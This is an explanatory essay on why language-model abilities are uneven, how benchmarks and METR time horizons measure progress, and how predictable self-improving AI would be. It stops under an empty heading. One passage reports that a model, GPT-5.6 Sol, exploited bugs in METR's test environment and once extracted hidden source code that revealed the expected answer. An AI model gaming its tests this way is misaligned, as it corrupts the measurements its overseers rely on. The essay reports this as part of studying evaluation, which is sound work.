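# Can AI built on language models overcome its unevenness, and how predictable would self-improving AI be?

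## How language models are built and how their progress is measured

A large language model is a neural network, a program that learns to predict text by adjusting the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are built around such networks. As of late 2026, these systems write software, work for days on research tasks and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They also get some very easy things wrong. Researchers call their abilities uneven, or jagged, because the systems do very well compared with people on some tasks and poorly on others that look no harder.

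Two events from November 2026 show how wide the spread is. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every deduction. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search in certain directions while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and by the end Claude had far surpassed him. He does not yet understand all of the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent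 groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day.

Four days after the announcement, researchers at Google published a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies fail both. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

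The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, although a child can count the mugs. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam targets known weak spots. They also tested the models without tools, whereas Alpöge and Claude had a proof checker that rejected every mistake.

### From text prediction to agents

Developers build a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The developer cuts a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. For example, if "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" and the network gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty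 is about 0.51. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. The program adjusts all the network's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

Training a network to predict text rewards many skills besides grammar. A network that can do arithmetic will better predict the last line of a worked sum, and one that can follow a plot will better predict the end of a detective story. But pretraining rewards the likely continuation, which may be false. Developers then train the network further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which turns a predictor of documents into a system that answers questions.

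The next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, matters most for the recent results. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs that Lean can verify or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem. If three out of sixty-four pass, the training program adjusts the network so that the steps in those three become more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can find methods that no person has shown it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers of all the major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and that the year's gains came largely without bigger training runs.

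The method needs a way to check whether an output is successful, so it is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. This difficulty is one suspected cause of unevenness.

A trained model can also do better by using more computation when it answers a question. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out a long chain of working before answering gives the model more computation to use on the problem. It also lets the model find an error and go back. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", in 2024. Users can also run a model many times on one problem and keep the best attempt, which works very well when a checker can identify that attempt and less well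 otherwise. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning brought far smaller gains on questions about pictures than on text and symbols, and pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

An agent is a model that surrounding software, known as a scaffold or harness, runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the output to the model's text, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. One agent can start others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and the task of designing an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents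 for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop.

"Language model" can mean two things, and arguments about the limits of AI often switch between them. A bare model is the trained network alone. A language-model-based system is the network together with its tools, memory, repeated sampling and surrounding software. A bare model may make mistakes when multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, while a system with a calculator will get the answer right. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models. If he is right, that is evidence about what the network can do by itself, but much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do, since nobody has to deploy the network by itself.

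### Benchmarks and the capability index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of four-option questions on subjects from history to astronomy. Lee (2026) traces its history in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores then stopped rising, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The benchmark had saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished good models from better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

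That makes long trends hard to draw, since the models of 2020 and those of 2026 have hardly a useful test in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by fitting one number to many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines Epoch AI's scores from 41 benchmarks. In simplified form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1:

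expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. For example, if an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the middle model's scores make it possible to place the old and new models on the same scale.

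The size of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a convention. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the data equally well, so Epoch AI fixed two scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 85 to 100. A single score also doesn't show how uneven a model is, since two models with equal scores can have quite different weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

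### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more natural unit: how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has an AI agent try each task six times. For each agent it fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human task time, which one can write as

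chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b is the steepness and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That length h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

In spring 2026, commentators put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. With those values, b equals 1, and the curve gives a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. A 99% chance would require a task of about ten minutes. This partly supports Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar, although a fitted curve is less reliable at its far end. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result.

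A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent takes to do them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't succeed half the time on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in one METR estimate. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code.

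Lee gives these 50% horizons from METR's measurements:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

After that the numbers become unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few hard enough to set an upper limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 tasks out of 228 that take people 16 hours or more. Cheating also makes the estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.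 According to Metavert, its horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores those runs.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new test suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that some abilities are still improving exponentially while judgment lags behind coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

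Data from inside AI companies gives much shorter time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the capability index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap is expected, because an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, and the extrapolated horizons are guesses. But even a tenfold difference in speed leaves a factor of three or four to explain. A likely reason is that ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check.

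### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. Its doubling time, d, is then constant, and a starting value H₀ becomes H₀ × 2^(t/d) after time t. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

If a model's horizon is 4 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach 32 hours after a year and 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, after two years. With a doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about 43 hours in two years, so even a small difference in doubling time soon changes the forecast a lot.

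Both doubling times have had support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 post that introduced the method, found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found 196.5 days over the whole record, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Doubling every 196.5 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while doubling every 89 days means about 17 times. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, links the faster growth to the arrival of reasoning models. That explanation is plausible. If it is right, the trend has already changed once because developers found a new way to train models, and a forecaster has to decide which period's growth rate to project forward.

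Errors in the level of the time-horizon trend distort forecasts less than errors in its slope. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, a forecast for week-long tasks would be too early by a little over three doublings, which METR put at about two years on the slower trend. This holds only if the error stays the same size; if the gap between clean tasks and real work is widening, as Naam argues, the slope is wrong too.

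### Two questions

The first question is whether the unevenness will last. More training and better tools might fix the weak spots, or the architecture might limit what the models can do, however much data and computing power they are given.

The second is what would happen to these forecasts if AI systems took over AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the mechanism: a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, that model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. In a closed self-improvement loop, this would continue without waiting for any human step. Growth could then become faster than exponential, and a doubling time measured while people did most of the research would be a poor guide to later progress.

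Whether AI can overcome its unevenness affects how predictable self-improving AI would be, because AI research involves many kinds of tasks. Current systems are well suited to writing code and running experiments, but much less suited to deciding which experiments are worth running or whether a new evaluation measures anything useful. If those weaknesses persist, people will have to keep doing that work, and their speed will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

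## What uneven ability means and how it is measured

The word "jagged" entered the discussion of AI through an experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting it.

Some of the consultants did 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as thinking up ideas, grouping customers and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. The rest of the consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. A detail in the notes changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of the consultants without AI got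 the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

Both assignments look like ordinary consulting work, but GPT-4 helped consultants a lot with one and made their work worse on the other. The researchers picked the brand assignment because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how common tasks like that are. It also tested people working with GPT-4, and some of the harm came from consultants who accepted a persuasive wrong answer.

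Ethan Mollick, a co-author, drew the result in his newsletter as a castle wall seen from above. Tasks get harder with distance from the centre, and a circle marks tasks that people would call equally hard. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, which bulges far outside the circle in some directions and falls well inside it in others. For example, Mollick wrote that GPT-4 could write a sonnet but not a poem of exactly fifty words. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence", pointing out that models able to solve hard maths problems also answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. He contrasted them with people, whose abilities mostly grow together from birth to adulthood.

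### Three things under one name

People use "jagged" or "uneven" to describe at least three different patterns, and they often cite evidence for one when arguing about another.

One pattern is a lasting difference in ability between domains, which asking again or rewording the request wouldn't remove. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, saying it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, backed by complaints from other users.

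A model can also get one question right and a nearly identical one wrong. For example, if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is one of them. In 2024 some of the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, often got this wrong, and changing only the numbers could take the same model from mostly right to mostly wrong. Not knowing how families work can't explain that change, since every version requires the same reasoning.

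The last is the gap between a model's best and typical performance when it repeats the same task. ShellBench is a new test of how AI agents handle personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, ShellBench's developers ran every task three times under identical conditions. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents also overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of attempts, which looks much more like a consistent weakness than bad luck.

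Which pattern a model shows matters because the remedies differ. Taking the majority answer of several runs makes a model more consistent, which helps on questions it usually gets right but hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five runs raises that to about 94%. If it gets the question right 20% of the time, the same vote lowers that to about 6%.

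Psychologists make a related distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, which is how the ability shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. A model can also fail for shallow reasons, such as the format in which it has to answer. So one wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, though the failure still matters to someone relying on the model for the task.

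### Scoring a model against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put numbers on differences between domains. The team, from Google DeepMind, takes a set of tests that people have also sat. For each test it converts the model's score, x, into standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (x − human average) / human standard deviation

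It then caps the z-scores at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate the result. The list of z-scores is the model's profile, and the jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of that list. A model has a J of zero if it beats people by the same margin on every test or trails them by the same margin on every test.

Morris and colleagues work through an example using a maths competition for American school students (AIME) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). The last column, calculated from their formula, is for an imaginary model that gets everything right.

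| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 15 (z = 2.50) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 100% (z = 1.57) |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed at about the level of the top 3% of the human comparison group in maths but the bottom 16% on the puzzles. Its successor improved on both, but much more on the puzzles, so J fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Morris and colleagues use this example to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two tests.

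The index should be read with care. Even the perfect model has a J of 0.47, because a perfect score is further above the average in the maths competition than in the puzzles. The tests also limit how high a model can score. Gemini 3 Pro was within one question of full marks in maths, so from then on only the puzzles could change J much, and J was almost bound to fall. The two comparison groups also contain different kinds of people, and Morris and colleagues call the maths group experts. If ordinary adults had sat the maths competition, the average would have been much lower and both models would have looked more uneven.

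The results also depend on which tests are chosen. Morris and colleagues discuss choosing them by mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as writing and coding, or by what people use AI for. A short list can hide a weakness inside an average, and a long one becomes unreadable (one European catalogue of working skills has about 14,000 entries). Morris and colleagues also compare the model without tools to people without tools. Giving either one a calculator would change its profile.

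### Would people look uneven to a machine?

No person is equally good at everything, and even the average abilities of many people are uneven. Morris and colleagues therefore define the average human profile as smooth, whatever its shape, and count a model as jagged only to the extent that its profile differs. They call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric".

The formula also works in reverse. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is the standard and the average person takes the tests, with the units unchanged, the person scores −1.99 in maths and +1.02 in the puzzles, and J is again 1.50. J measures only how much two ability profiles differ, without identifying either as the odd one, so by this measure people are exactly as jagged relative to the model as the model is relative to people.

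*FlowBench* (2026) provides some evidence that human ability also looks uneven when compared with that of models. It tests whether someone can work out from a picture how objects would be arranged after a movement. People correctly answered 87.2% of the questions about simple relations, such as which object is closer to another, but only 71.3% of those that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less, from 94.2% to 85.6%. When the movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that would have been correct before the movement. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact margins are only indicative.

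*FlowBench* also suggests that models are not weak at all visual tasks. Models that miscount steaming mugs can judge distances better than the people who set them the counting task.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test made up of sequences to continue, bases its scale of difficulty on a language model. It measures a sequence's complexity by how many bits Qwen3-14B, a small open model, needs to describe it. Text to which the model assigns a lower probability takes more bits. In one item, the months are spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered, so that March becomes hcr3. Five terms of this sequence take about as many bits as thirteen terms of another in the exam, because strings like hcr3 hardly ever occur in writing. The item's place on the scale doesn't depend on how quickly a schoolchild would spot the pattern. Qwen3-14B couldn't find the reversal by itself, but a hint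 that named it was enough.

Unevenness is still real. Offices, laws and safety checks are built on assumptions about what people can do, and comparing a model with people shows where those assumptions will fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make this point about hiring in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. An employer tests an applicant's special skills and assumes the basic perception and reasoning that nearly all adults share, but nobody can assume that a model has them.

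Measuring models against people can still be unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people who sit a test often get instructions and practice rounds, while the model is given only the question. Critics also sometimes hold models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

### Gaps between the things a model knows

J can't detect a model that answers one question correctly and stumbles on a near copy of it, because each test score is already an average over many questions. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of this more local unreliability. He puts all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together, and scatters points along it at random where the model knows the right answer. Between two known points it has to interpolate. The right answer follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, so it can change sharply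 over a short distance. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest halfway, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. A long gap is bad both because its middle is further from anything the model has learned and because more tasks fall inside it.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are placed at random, the span a user lands on is, on average, twice as long as the average span. This is one reason a model can feel worse in use than expected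 from its developer's figures, but it applies only where those figures give short and long gaps equal weight. A benchmark that draws its questions at random from what users ask would land in the long gaps as often as users do.

Gans treats a bigger and better-trained model as a bridge with more pylons. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which halves every error. But the walker still spends 80% of the way on the long spans, where the worst error is four times the worst on a short span. In Gans's account, scaling makes AI more reliable everywhere but proportionally just as jagged.

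That result depends on where new knowledge is added. If it is always added at random, or always splits every span in the same way, the proportions never change. A developer who looked for the long spans and added knowledge there would even them out, and Gans lists regular spacing as a separate way to improve a system. The model also doesn't explain why whole domains, such as vision, lag behind others. But it does show that a system can improve steadily and still fail on easy questions, which people on both sides of the argument tend to forget.

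### One general factor and many uneven models

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, which may at first seem to conflict with calling every model uneven. Greg Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the smallest number of dimensions that would account for the variation in models' scores. One dimension, general capability, accounts for much of it. The next, which Burnham named Claudiness, distinguishes models that are strong at agentic work but weaker at vision and maths, as Claude models were at the time.

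Abilities can be highly correlated across models even when each model is very uneven. For example, imagine three models that score 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the average person in maths, and 3, 2 and 1 below in vision. The correlation between maths and vision is perfect, and one number per model is enough to explain every difference between them. Yet each model is far better at maths than at vision, and each has a J of 1.50. A correlation depends only on how models differ from one another, so it is unaffected by their average score on each test, which is where the shared weakness in vision shows up.

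So Karpathy's contrast was half right. Models' abilities rise together, much as a child's do, but they start at very different levels relative to human abilities. Human test scores can't show any such differences, because psychologists set the average person's score to the same value on every test.

Prunty and colleagues found something close to the toy example in real systems. They ran six models from Google and OpenAI, most of them small or a generation old, on more than 19,000 benchmark questions. Two other runs of language models had rated how heavily each question draws on various abilities, which the team merged into eight. For each model and ability, they estimated the level of demand at which performance breaks down. On this logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, averaged 3.70, while four of the others averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. Scores varied far more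 between abilities than between models, and the six-model average was 5.59 for factual knowledge but 0.29 for object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight.

The order was also largely the same in every model. Knowledge, language and social understanding ranked highest, and reasoning about objects and how to use them ranked lowest. The size of the differences is less reliable, because a level 4 demand on memory needn't be as hard as a level 4 demand on object tracking. Raw accuracy ranged only from 46% to 65% across the abilities. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses isn't fixed, even if it is slow to change. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, above its own average, while the next best model scored 2.37. A flaw in the scale can't explain this exception, because it would affect all six models alike.

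Another reason not to read too much into the general factor is that models released over several years differ mainly in how new they are, and newer ones are better at nearly everything. Scores that all rise with time will correlate strongly, whether or not the abilities behind them have much in common.

### Humanity's First Exam

The exam that Google researchers published in November 2026 is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the floor, a system's worst performance across a set of tasks. Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts showing a new model's silliest mistakes. They sorted these failures into narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following an instruction about format, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The final exam groups each surviving seed question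 with three closely related ones, for a total of 544 questions in 136 families across 20 categories.

This design covers two of the patterns described earlier, since it varies the wording and repeats each question. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they solved every family when they had four tries and got credit for the best. Under the consistency rule, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

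A fall from 97% to 86% looks like a hidden weakness, but any requirement to be right many times in a row lowers a score. How far it should fall depends on how many answers the rule covers. The consistency score combines four tries with the four questions in a family, which makes sixteen answers. (Four answers alone couldn't produce the published figures. A model that is right 96% of the time would get all four right at least 84% of the time, even in the worst case, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.)

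If errors were independent and each answer had a 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting all sixteen right would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. With a 96% chance per answer it would be 52%, and with 98% it would be 72%. The actual average is 86%, far above all of these, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. The top models have no trouble with most families. If all the mistakes fall in the remaining 14% or so, then roughly one answer in five is wrong there.

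The best models' errors on easy questions come from a limited number of real weak spots, most of them involving pictures, rather than from random careless slips. Within those weak spots, the models are still right more often than not on average, and taking a majority vote would help on at least some of the questions. Smaller and cheaper models can be far less consistent. All twelve models in the main comparison solved at least 98.5% of the families when given four tries, but the least consistent solved only 18.6% under the strict rule.

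Under that rule, a person who got 97% of such questions right, with occasional lapses of attention, would also lose credit for many families of questions. People's lapses are probably more random than the models' errors. If so, a person would lose more families than a model that made the same number of mistakes.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

On tests that stay the same, models are improving at the tasks they do worst. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the past six months. Some of that progress reflects how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues picked them using five models from the first half of 2026, which makes the exam harder for those models than for any later one. Even so, scores of 96% to 98% on questions picked to expose failures leave little doubt that the newer models are better at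 answering them.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar turn-based game without stating the goal, so the system has to explore to work out what counts as winning. The test wasn't built from the mistakes of one generation of models. For years, learning a new game by experimenting was a standard example of something people could do easily and AI couldn't. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

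ShellBench is evidence against this, or at least shows how much improvement is still needed. Its tasks involve outdated information and require agents to keep track of several things at once, and the best agents fail more than a third of attempts. Results also depend on the harness, the software surrounding the model. One Meta model scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, so some of what users experience as a model's worst performance comes from the system around it.

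Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, accepts that the best performance keeps rising but argues that the gap between best and worst is growing, because the worst is still well below human level. He wrote this in May, before the results from *ARC-AGI-3* and Google's exam. His claim could be true even if the worst performance is improving. If a system's worst score on some open-ended scale rises from 40 to 70 while its best rises from 80 to 130, the gap widens from 40 to 60. The same results could then be reported as the weakness going away or getting worse, depending on whether one looks only at the worst score or only at the gap.

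Whether the gap widens or narrows also depends on the scale. In the same example, the best score falls from 2 times the worst to about 1.9 times, so the gap narrows slightly in proportion. In Gans's bridge example, by contrast, the difference between the errors halves while their ratio stays the same. Because the units of a capability index are a convention, data alone cannot settle whether the gap between the best and worst abilities is widening in general.

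Human standard deviations can't measure ability beyond what people have achieved. Nobody can say how many standard deviations above the average person a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is, because no person has managed one. The index of Morris and colleagues caps such scores at its limit. Once all of a model's strongest abilities have reached that limit, further gains in them can't raise J, though gains in its weakest abilities can still lower it. A falling J among future models will mostly mean that they are getting better at what they are bad at, which is useful to know but doesn't show how far their strongest abilities have advanced.

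The floor is also more useful for most practical purposes, because a system can do a job well enough only if its weakest necessary skill is good enough. Whether a system is good enough for AI research is a separate question, because that work may not require the skills it is worst at. Coey warns that when a very uneven system's worst performance finally matches a person's, its average will already be far beyond human level, so anyone waiting for that match will get a late signal.

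This signal may also never fully appear. The worst score found across all possible tasks depends on how hard people search for failures, and they are searching harder. Along with the exam, Google opened a three-week competition for the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If the winning entries go into the next version of the exam, its scores will start low however much the models have improved.

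## Why language models are uneven

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argued that AI may keep getting better and still be bad at things that matter. She gave several reasons. Developers can train a model intensively only on tasks whose results they can check. Much of the knowledge people use at work never gets into a prompt, some jobs need hands or eyes, and in some settings people are trying to make the model fail. Other researchers add that models are good at whatever their developers chose to train them on. These causes would make a model uneven even if its architecture, which some critics blame instead, had no limits.

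### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning improves a model through repeated practice, so it works best on tasks that a model can practise. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives three requirements for this: the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Proving a theorem in Lean meets all three, but choosing a business strategy doesn't, because a company can't rerun the last five years, and if it succeeds, nobody can be sure that the strategy was the reason.

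A task can fail these tests without being hard. Toner mentions planning a child's summer, which involves weighing day camps, week-long camps, reviews, and where friends are going. Most parents manage it, but a program to score the plan is difficult to write.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. A new diet, for example, is easy to propose but very hard to verify, because finding out whether eating only bison and broccoli is healthy would take years.

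The word "law" overstates the precision of Wei's claim, because verifiability has no unit of measurement. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to score is unlikely to become popular, so this evidence covers few of the tasks on which he predicts slow progress.

The stages of training after pretraining favour checkable tasks, and this matters more now than it did when pretraining drove most of the gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from those later stages.

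### Does practice on maths help with anything else?

If training on maths also made a model a better strategist, the shortage of checkable strategy tasks wouldn't matter much. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a controlled test of this kind of carry-over. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences, which scored the whole reply without seeing a correct answer.

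| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice on maths raised the code score by 24 points, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but less than training on chat did, and training on more questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, which another team trained on 46 times as many such questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the maths-trained copy. Skills carried over much better from chat to maths. Training on chat alone improved the model's maths nearly as much as training on maths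 did, except on the hardest competition problems.

This suggests that training a model on open-ended tasks to even out its abilities needn't make it much worse elsewhere. It also gives less reason to hope that training on maths and code will improve all its other abilities.

I would not stretch either conclusion very far.

The model is tiny by current standards, and a base model can improve with almost any further training. A language model also judged the conversations, and its approval of a reply is weak evidence that the strategy works. No comparable public experiment covers the largest models.

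### Grading with rubrics

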